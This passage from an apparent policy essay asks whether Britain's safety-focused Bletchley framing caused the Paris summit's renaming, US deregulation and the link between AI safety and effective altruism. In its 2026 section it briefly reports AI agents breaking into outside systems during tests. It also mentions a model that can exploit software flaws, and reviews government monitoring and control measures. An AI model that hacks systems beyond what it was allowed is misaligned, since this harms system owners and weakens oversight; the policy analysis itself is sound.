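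*France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) explains that the French commission also suspected that talk of frontier risk was helping to justify barriers that would protect the dominant companies, most of them American. This objection had little to do with tone. Pouget's example is the 2023 American executive order, which required providers of computing power to report when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign development, assist economic espionage and reinforce American domination. Pouget remarked that the commission seemed unimpressed that American companies had to report too. He concluded that the French vision was "at least in part designed to oppose" the American and British habit of treating AI as a security problem.

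If he is right, France was partly resisting the effects of frontier-safety policy, since rules for the most powerful models might hinder countries that were trying to catch up. In that case, presenting the summit as a matter of national security, one of the realistic alternatives in 2023, would have given France more to oppose. A summit on all AI harms would have given it less to oppose, but would also have started less work on frontier risk for France to drop.

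### The French motives and their dates

Many of France's aims for the summit predated the framing. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, according to Pouget, and for at least a decade the French government had treated open-source software as a way to make France and Europe more independent. France's audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), divides the national AI strategy into phases. From 2018 to 2022 the government concentrated on research. In late 2021 it announced a second phase, carried out mostly from 2023, to spread AI through the economy. Macron announced the third phase at the Paris summit, so the event served partly to relaunch a seven-year-old national programme.

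The AI commission belongs to the same effort. Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, created it in September 2023 to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from a French research data centre. This was before Bletchley but three months after Sunak had announced his summit, so the date alone does not prove that Britain had no influence on the commission. The commission's brief is better evidence of its independence, because it was about France's place in an industry.

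The commission told Macron that AI could raise French output by €250 billion to €420 billion a year within ten years, but that France risked a "historic downgrade" if it did not invest. It recommended public investment of €5 billion a year for five years, compared with an existing effort that OPECST recorded as about €3 billion over eight years. A government that believed these estimates would have wanted investors and entrepreneurs at its summit whatever Britain had said in 2023.

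France also had a company to promote. Arthur Mensch and his co-founders started Mistral, which builds language models and releases some of them openly, in April 2023, before Sunak announced his summit. Investors had valued Mistral at $2 billion by the time Pouget wrote. Transformer pointed out that its co-founders include Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

In November 2023, while negotiators were settling the terms of the EU's AI Act, the French government tried to weaken the new restrictions on powerful models and, in Pouget's words, "almost sank" the law. Mistral also lobbied for softer rules. This happened in the same month as Bletchley, so it does not count as an earlier cause, but it shows that France resisted rules on frontier AI for reasons that a gentler British message would not have removed. The AI Act would have imposed legal duties on Mistral, which the declaration on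 catastrophic harm that the French government signed at Bletchley did not.

France had also tried for years to attract foreign investors through an annual event at Versailles called Choose France. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that other European countries had asked whether the summit would do something similar for them. In Paris, Macron advertised French nuclear power to companies that needed electricity for data centres, and CSIS thought the long guest list had helped his search for investment. GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) links the change from "safety" to "action" to European leaders' second thoughts about how early AI laws had affected competitiveness. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* interprets the broader themes as part of a French effort to gain independence and standing. These are commentators' interpretations,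 but they fit France's earlier record.

The evidence of demands from poorer countries is more recent. In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission proposed that everyone who invested heavily in computing power should give 1% of it to developing countries. In July, Bouverot described a "very loud and clear message" from the governments and organisations she met that they wanted to take part in AI and needed computing power, data and training to do so. She had met representatives of Nigeria and India, among others, at the United Nations the day before. These governments had lacked computing power long before Britain held a summit and would have asked for it without one, though some may have been reacting to Bletchley, which most countries did not attend.

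The demand also helped France by making its competition with American companies look like a cause other countries shared. Pouget warned that those countries would need convincing that France was not simply protecting its own would-be national champions.

### Seoul and New Delhi

South Korea kept the safety agenda when it hosted the next summit in Seoul, six months after Bletchley, and companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Britain's framing had evidently not made the subject unacceptable to the next host. The Seoul summit also had a new title, so organisers can rename a summit without abandoning its purpose.

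Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, however, and could protect its own agenda there. CSIS counts only 11 signatories at Seoul, mostly Western and including the EU, compared with 29 at Bletchley. The focus on safety may have lasted until May 2024 partly because fewer governments had to agree on it. Macron had received his commission's report two months before Seoul, so French thinking was already moving away from Bletchley's approach while the Seoul summit still followed it.

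India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. It did not have France's reasons for promoting Mistral, so the title suggests a cause wider than French industrial policy. The word "safety" may have gained a bad reputation at Bletchley and kept it, or India may have had its own reasons. In March 2024 the Indian government advised companies to seek permission before deploying certain AI models, then quickly reversed course after industry criticism. That episode would have made ministers cautious about regulation regardless of Bletchley.

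India had also co-chaired the Paris summit, so New Delhi is not an independent test of what happened there. Britain helped run both summits that kept safety at the centre, and India helped run the two later ones that moved away from it. Those two also took place after the American election. The choice of host, the passage of time and the change of government in Washington could therefore each explain the pattern, and four summits are too few to separate their effects. The dates of the French decisions are more informative, because they at least show that Bouverot had rejected the word "safety" before the American election.

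### The name and the wider loss of interest

Bouverot's testimony is direct evidence that the framing led to the renaming, and a British summit with a different title might have avoided her objection. There is no comparable testimony about the wider loss of interest in risk. *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* attributes the optimistic mood partly to a deliberate choice by Macron and his aides, and partly to a larger shift within the AI world.

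Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI executives, government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting large data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. The executives had a commercial interest in such projects, so their account needs some caution, but it agrees with what leaders said in public and with Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that discussion of present harms was muted too.

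The fate of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's plan for regulating AI is stronger evidence. The commission had wanted the summit to lay the foundations of a World AI Organization, created by treaty and able to set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors examined them. States and intergovernmental bodies would have had half the seats, and researchers, companies and other groups the rest. The commission dismissed the idea that current AI could end humanity, but it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems because the hypothetical dangers still called for "vigilance".

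Governments founded no such organisation in Paris. They reaffirmed a commitment to begin a dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations and launched a platform for AI in the public interest. The commission's plan was ambitious and might have failed in any year. But if French leaders had only been reacting against Britain's talk of catastrophe, they would probably have pushed harder for a home-grown alternative that avoided it. Instead, binding rules of any kind played little part in the summit, which suggests that support for regulation had declined more generally.

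France continued some safety work. A review of French AI policy published in ActuIA in December 2024 described France as the only EU member state in the international network of AI safety institutes. The main loss in Paris was national leaders' attention to safety, at a time when the companies' frameworks and Bengio's report had given them something specific to discuss.

How much the framing contributed to the loss of the safety agenda in Paris depends on whether the alternative was no British summit or a broader one. Bouverot said that France had volunteered to host the next summit because Britain had organised Bletchley, so without a British summit there would probably have been no safety agenda in Paris to lose. Compared with a broader British summit, the framing probably removed the word "safety" from the title and gave France a position to define itself against. It is much harder to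 show that the framing prevented a proper discussion of frontier risk, because Mistral, the search for investment and the wish for independence from American companies had already given France reasons to want a different summit.

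## Did the framing provoke the change in US policy?

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, ending developers' legal duty to report to the government on their most advanced systems. This was a greater loss than the title of a summit for anyone who wanted governments to monitor frontier AI. In the following months, Vice President JD Vance derided "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris, and the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The people responsible usually gave reasons, complaining about regulation, censorship, left-wing politics and foreign interference, but hardly ever about warnings of catastrophe.

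### The promise to repeal Biden's order

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The order covered civil rights, consumers and workers as well as frontier models, so Republicans could have objected to much of it for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk or Britain.

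Trump kept the promise in his first week. A few weeks later, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the repeal in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". The fears it quotes are about algorithms that are "unsafe, ineffective, or biased" and threaten Americans' rights, rather than about catastrophe. The phrases come from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, a year before Bletchley.

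The Bletchley summit probably had little to do with the repeal of Biden's AI order. Biden's officials wrote the order, Republicans objected to it for domestic reasons, and almost any Republican who won in 2024 would have revoked it. The British framing's share of responsibility for the repeal is therefore closer to 5% than to 50%, and may be zero.

### Senator Cruz's letter

The most direct link to Britain is a letter Ted Cruz sent to Attorney General Merrick Garland on 21 November 2024, sixteen days after the election. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent. American law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to disclose it. Cruz was about to become the committee's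 chairman and, like the incoming administration, already wanted to repeal Biden's order, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

The long extracts in Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* show that he objected to three British activities in particular:

- AISI, the British institute, was opening an office in San Francisco.
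- In April 2024 the American and British governments had signed a memorandum to align how they evaluate AI models. Cruz complained that Congress had given no explicit direction for this and had not received the text.
- That same week, AISI and GovAI were holding an invitation-only conference in San Francisco on "frontier AI safety frameworks", the kind of document that companies had promised at Seoul. It was due to start on the day that the world's AI safety institutes finished their first joint meeting in the city.

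He added that GovAI's staff, working independently, had lobbied in Washington, answered government consultations and spoken at a Senate forum. He thought they had also helped shape draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute.

Cruz wrote that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", citing its inclusion of unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. This is an odd description, since GovAI was running a conference on severe risks at the time. Cruz did mention those risks, but he put both "severe risks" and "protect" in quotation marks, apparently because he doubted that the public needed protecting. Nothing else in the published extracts comes closer to an attack on talk of catastrophe. He was much more worried about censorship. The EU had pursued Elon Musk's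 company X for failing to censor what Cruz called "alleged 'misinformation'", and he feared that importing Europe's AI policies would bring its powers of censorship too. He also expected foreign rules to put the United States behind China.

The letter is better evidence of a reaction to foreign involvement than of one to alarmism. The law Cruz invoked applies based on who directs and pays a lobbyist, regardless of what the lobbyist believes. He made much the same complaint about the EU's San Francisco office and an international AI treaty that Biden had joined in September, neither of which came out of Bletchley. If talk of extinction had provoked him, he could easily have quoted some, but he criticized GovAI's views on inequality and didn't mention its work on dangerous models.

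The framing still played a part in this, because it led Britain to set up an institute whose work depended on companies in California. If the British summit had covered all AI harms, Britain might have sent fewer officials to San Francisco. But the agenda would also have included inequality, bias and misinformation, the subjects Cruz found most suspect, so he, at least, would probably have objected more.

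The letter did little, if any, visible damage. FedScoop reported that GovAI called itself "strictly independent" and promised to cooperate with the authorities if required. Garland left office two months later. The promise to repeal Biden's order came four months before the letter, so the letter can't explain it.

### Vance in Paris

Near the start of his speech on 11 February 2025, Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he recalled had been the title of an earlier conference. He was referring to Britain's summit in order to reject its subject, so he had Britain's framing in mind, or at least the summit's name.

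The rest of the speech is weaker evidence of a backlash. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), the speech had 95 sentences and lasted about fifteen and a half minutes. Vance used the word "safety" five times, in four sentences. He never mentioned extinction, existential risk, catastrophe or people losing control of AI. By comparison, he spent more than a minute and a half on American workers and about as long on authoritarian governments.

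He came closest to the subject at the end, when he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons were "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones, and he thought the same might be true of AI. He concluded that holding back was the greater danger.

His actual grievances were these:

1. **Regulation.** Vance said that excessive rules could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". His examples were the EU's laws on online content and personal data. Neither is about frontier AI, and the EU had passed both before Sunak announced his summit.
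2. **Incumbents.** He observed that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were often those who already led the market, and said politicians should ask whom a safety rule would benefit.
3. **Censorship.** He objected to governments that police "so-called misinformation" and to large companies that might use AI to control what people think.
4. **Ideological bias.** He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would be free of such agendas.

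The second grievance is somewhat connected to the framing. The heads of leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement, and their companies then attended the Bletchley summit. Vance named no company, but someone who already distrusted these firms could easily see their warnings as an attempt to keep competitors out. French officials and the Oxford scholars suspected something similar. But Britain was not asking for the rules Vance objected to. Sunak had put off legislation, and AISI's testing was voluntary.

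The British government deliberately left bias and misinformation out of the Bletchley agenda, although critics of the framing had wanted more attention to them. A broader summit might have pleased the critics in London, but it would have given Vance more to criticise.

R Street's commentary, published on the day of the speech, gives the interpretation that best supports a backlash. It contrasts Vance with the "pessimistic and foreboding" tone of the earlier summits and borrows *Wired* magazine's description of Bletchley as a "doom-obsessed mess". R Street, which was sympathetic to Vance, evidently took his line about the conference title as a rejection of the focus on doom, and he may have meant it that way. But it summed up what he had rejected as "European-style" regulation that limits speech and tries to prevent harm in advance, which describes the EU much better than Sunak's government.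 Vance ended by conceding that not all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters".

American negotiators reportedly also asked for the Paris statement to leave out existential risk. If so, this is the only American act aimed directly at the most extreme part of the subject. But the Bletchley Declaration hadn't used the word "existential" either, so its absence from the Paris text was nothing new. The United States then refused to sign the Paris statement even though it left the word out, so the Americans must have had another reason for refusing.

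### Two institutes drop "safety"

On 14 February, three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", which were risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He wrote that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

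"Always" was an exaggeration, since Sunak had originally included bias in the institute's testing.

Axios reported the new name as part of a wider move away from safety led by the Trump administration, and ministers may have been courting Washington. Kyle's remarks on speech and bias addressed two of Vance's complaints almost point by point, and he told Parliament that American companies had "led the way" in taking security risks seriously. Britain and the United States had also just declined to sign the Paris statement. But the new name came only three days after Vance's speech, so the plan probably predated it. Ministers could already have known Trump's views on AI policy, which had been public for months.

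The institute's work changed less than its name. Kyle set up a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He also moved work on bias to other parts of his department. But he kept the institute working on the risk that most resembles science fiction. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain could not afford to ignore it.

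Britain dropped the word "safety" and some work on present harms but kept its focus on catastrophic risk. One would expect a government retreating from alarmism to do the opposite. If ministers were trying to please Washington, they evidently thought it objected to the work on bias rather than the focus on catastrophic risk.

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, echoing Cruz and Vance. In this case the name did have British origins. The Biden administration had set up its testing process to mirror the safety institutes in Britain and the EU, according to a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). If Britain had called its own body a security institute in 2023, Lutnick might not have renamed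 the American one.

Dislike of the word "safety" extended beyond Trump's circle, however. Axios notes that in 2024, while Biden was still president, a House committee approved Republican Jay Obernolte's bipartisan bill to create a testing body called the "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability".

CAISI continued testing. By May 2026 it had carried out about 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that companies had not yet released, the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul reported in *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. It focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which were also among the British government's concerns in 2023. MacCarthy had correctly predicted that the work could continue under another name. It is less clear whether the old name had ever harmed the work, since Trump's officials could have kept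 both.

### The return to testing in 2026

For about a year, the change in US policy looked settled. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), another law firm's note, describes Trump's earlier orders on AI as largely about deregulation and state laws. One from July 2025 targeted "woke AI" in the federal government. In March 2026 the White House presented a national framework that, according to Jurnalul, favoured faster adoption and ruled out a new federal agency to regulate AI.

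In April, Anthropic announced that it would restrict the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it can find and exploit flaws in software. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about it, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models.

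The administration was divided over how far to go. Officials at first briefed companies on an order that would have made government review of new models compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft made the review voluntary but allowed 90 days for it. Trump called off the signing in May, hours before it was due to take place. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*). Gold (2026) noted in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that an announcement about the new testing agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website around the same time.

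Trump signed a shorter version on 2 June. He asked companies to hand over their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, and told the security agencies to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit. The White House said it would not oversee all new models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". NPR still called the order a shift from the administration's hands-off approach, and attributed the shift to officials' alarm at more powerful models, particularly Mythos (carried by Prairie Public as *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,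 2026).

Over the summer several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord whose voluntary terms Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to:

- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
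- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to supervise all this.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

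Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Vance is a member. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a fierce critic of effective altruism, is an outside participant. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The members must also consider the possible downsides of excessive regulation. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), published on the conservative site RedState, adds that the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

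The US government's tone had changed since Paris. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning to companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Clayton said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he used Anthropic's most recent incident to explain why his group was considering compulsory reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the first results: a demand that developers disclose incidents immediately, an order for a Pentagon official to design the process, and voluntary guidance from NIST and two security agencies.

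By November the administration was willing to discuss testing with China. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump's officials were offering China more on testing than the other participants at Bletchley had, since China joined the general discussion there but not the smaller meeting on safety testing.

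### What drove policy each way

Capabilities and incidents explain the return to testing quite well, without any need for US officials to have reconsidered Bletchley. The June order followed Mythos within two months. The accord and the talk of compulsory reporting came after the summer's break-ins, and Clayton himself made the link. The order also dealt mainly with models that are good at hacking, the capability that prompted it.

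They explain the change of 2025 less well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, and R Street cited this "DeepSeek moment" as a wake-up call about competition. But the Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order six months earlier, and Cruz had written his letter in November. DeepSeek added urgency to a change whose direction had already been decided by an election and by grievances about regulation and speech.

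Trump's administration also offers a rough test of the backlash theory. If talk of catastrophe had offended Republicans, they should have resisted it when it came back. Instead they put biological weapons, unintended hacking and control of models on their own agenda. Trump even ordered his government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, a more dramatic term than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The old objections from the letter and the speech survived. In June 2026 the White House was still worried about free speech and burdening industry. In October, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, argued that slowing down would not stop "other adversaries", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. In the same interview he insisted that companies must make sure their products are safe and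 that the government would not simply take their word for it.

One weakness of this test is that minds may change when a danger becomes concrete, so the officials who acted on Mythos in 2026 could still have been put off by speculation in 2023. Leicht's argument about premature warnings would predict this. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says that Trump himself does not share the fear of AI escaping control and insists that nobody can hold back its development.

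The US has not yet restored the legal duty to report that disappeared with Biden's order. Pressure for binding rules now comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November for compulsory independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) contrasts these recommendations with the federal government's policy of letting companies police themselves.

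The main obstacle to an AI bill in Congress is a presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections, Wiblin thought a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed, but that overriding a veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin presents a podcast with roots in effective altruism and wants such a law, so he may be too optimistic about the 60. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans, and almost as large a share of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. If Britain's warnings had turned Republicans in general against AI safety, their support would probably be much lower.

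## Did the framing tie AI safety to effective altruism and divide supporters of regulation?

People often judge a policy by who they think is behind it, so opponents of testing AI models can use effective altruism's scandals and odder beliefs to argue against it. The British government may have encouraged this in 2023 by giving the movement's concerns, and some researchers the movement had funded, a prominent place in official policy.

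It can be reasonable to discount a warning because of its source. Suppose three advisers warn a minister about AI, and each would be twice as likely to do so if the danger were real. If they reached their views independently, their warnings together multiply the odds that the danger is real by eight (2 × 2 × 2). If all three repeat what one funder believes, the warnings only double the odds. Shared funding therefore affects how many independent opinions the minister has heard. But testers can find out for themselves whether a particular model can help someone make a biological weapon, regardless of who funds the advisers.

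### The taskforce's connections

Journalists linked Sunak's policy to effective altruism before the Bletchley summit. In September 2023, Politico reported on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" over his AI plans. In October, *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a report by the British journalistic non-profit The Citizens, called the government's Frontier AI Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and accused it of putting "a far-off apocalypse" before present risks. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reported these findings on 30 October, two days before the summit.

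The most detailed claims concerned two researchers. Paul Christiano, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director. He was also a director of Ought, a research organisation that received $5 million in 2022 from a fund linked to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who was helping to plan the taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies.

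The taskforce's partner organisations had similar ties. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in May. Open Philanthropy's grant record *Center for AI Safety* lists four awards to it, worth about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano co-founded and whose testing team was another partner. So Sunak quoted a warning from an organisation supported by effective altruist money, and his taskforce worked with that organisation. This is the firmest link between the framing and the movement, and it doesn't depend on guesses about anyone's motives.

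But the taskforce was more varied than these ties suggest. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven advisers. Three came from national security, including the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and one was a practising family doctor. Byline Times called only one of the seven, Christiano, an effective altruist. It objected to another, Matt Clifford, because the founders of DeepMind had invested in his company, which is a tie to industry. The partners also included the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders came to the taskforce to design tests of AI's social effects, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the firm's work for the taskforce, later became chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the industry.

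These ties show that the government had recruited from a small field in which the same funder had supported many of the specialists. They do not establish The Citizens' inference that the taskforce might sideline public safety in favour of "a neoliberal digital future". The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that the technology department had only one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, so the department had to look elsewhere for testers. Ministers would have turned to much the same people for a summit framed around national security. A summit on all AI harms would have needed fewer of these specialists, and the government might have avoided some of this criticism, but it would also have had less expertise in testing for severe risks.

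### Scandals that began elsewhere

Effective altruism was in trouble before Sunak took up AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and American prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's best-known donors, with fraud. In April 2023, two months before Sunak announced his summit, the left-wing site Novara Media attacked the movement's role in British politics.

In *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, Tiratelli (2023) reported that Labour for the Long Term had given the Labour frontbencher Wes Streeting £30,000 for a policy adviser. The group denied any alignment with effective altruism. Tiratelli also found that donors prominent in the movement, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given £242,000 to a parliamentary group on future generations. He mentioned an AI takeover only in a list of the movement's worries, next to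 meteors and pandemics, and devoted much more space to housing policy. British hostility to the movement therefore predated the framing, but Sunak's taskforce gave critics a reason to direct that hostility at AI policy.

Effective altruists had also become involved in American party politics. Tiratelli described the movement as a leading funder of the Democratic Party before FTX failed. In 2022 it backed Carrick Flynn, a political novice who campaigned on preventing pandemics and lost a congressional primary in Oregon. His campaign made it the most expensive House primary ever. Republicans who later attacked AI safety as a Democratic donors' project could cite these episodes, but neither involved the British government.

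In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows to work on AI policy in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the defence, state and homeland security departments. Federal law allows non-profits to fund such placements, but many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest.

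The placements and the funding are well documented. Open Philanthropy had already published the names and backgrounds of its first 15 fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity, when Lazzaro wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence". It also listed a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellowship. *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, a profile in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, describes the Horizon Institute, which ran the later placements, as an attempt to supply government with people who understand new technology.

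It is less clear what the fellows did with their access. Critics in Politico's reporting feared they would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain companies now. Yet Blumenthal, who had a fellow in his office, led a committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI developers, which would constrain companies a great deal. This does not prove that the fellowship favoured licensing, but it makes it unlikely that the fellows were serving an industry plot against regulation.

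Two further disputes made the movement notorious in the technology industry. On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the directors had connections to effective altruism, and many commentators saw the dismissal as an attempt by safety campaigners to seize control, although the board accused Altman only of a lack of candour. He returned within days. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, and opponents criticised its backers. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public false confidence.

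Christiano connects the British and American disputes, but only weakly. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* drew attention to his estimate of a 50% chance of doom once AI reaches human-level intelligence, and to Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND, a research organisation that had helped shape Biden's executive order. His work for Britain may have strengthened his credentials, but he had already run a research team at OpenAI, and the American institute could have appointed him for that alone.

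Conservative media also repeated Politico's funding story about Washington, but not its earlier one about Sunak. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as backed by a "left-wing billionaire", and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined Horizon's fellows and their funding.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

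In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used these associations to explain why Americans distrust AI. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires who had spent $1 billion on the cause. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest source, replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognised.

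Weiss-Blatt's map is evidence of a concentrated group of funders, but Sacks also claimed that their "propaganda money" had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many other causes, including differences in government, media and job markets. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires emphasise. If he is right, the donors spent a great deal on a message that most of the public did not adopt.

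Roytburg's account of the attack does not mention Bletchley, Sunak or the British institute. Its only link to Britain is a mention of William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the Oxford philosophers who founded effective altruism. Sacks could have denounced the same donors and organisations even if Britain had never held a summit. Cruz's 2024 letter did have British targets, but the published extracts do not mention effective altruism.

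Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly measures how much the association with effective altruism hurt support for regulation. Researchers could show people the same proposal for testing AI models, tell half of them that effective altruists support it, and compare the answers. Ordinary voters might be the wrong people to ask, since many have probably never heard of the movement. Legislators and their staff know more about it but are much harder to recruit. Until someone runs such an experiment, the only evidence is what politicians did. By October 2026 Sacks was an outside participant in Trump's task force, which had asked for advice on controlling AI models. His campaign against the "doomers" had evidently not stopped the task force from taking up that subject, though it could still have delayed action while he was in office.

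The critics also contradicted one another. Tiratelli complained that effective altruism was drawn to neoliberal solutions, while Sacks treated it as a threat to an industry he wanted to leave unregulated. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a paper from a European group that campaigns on automated decision-making, suggested that the movement's ideas aligned with the Trump administration's political activity. Two months later, Trump's own adviser denounced the movement as a conspiracy. Each critic identified effective altruism with an opponent he or she already had, so many would probably have attacked frontier-safety policy even without the label.

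### A quarrel among people who wanted rules

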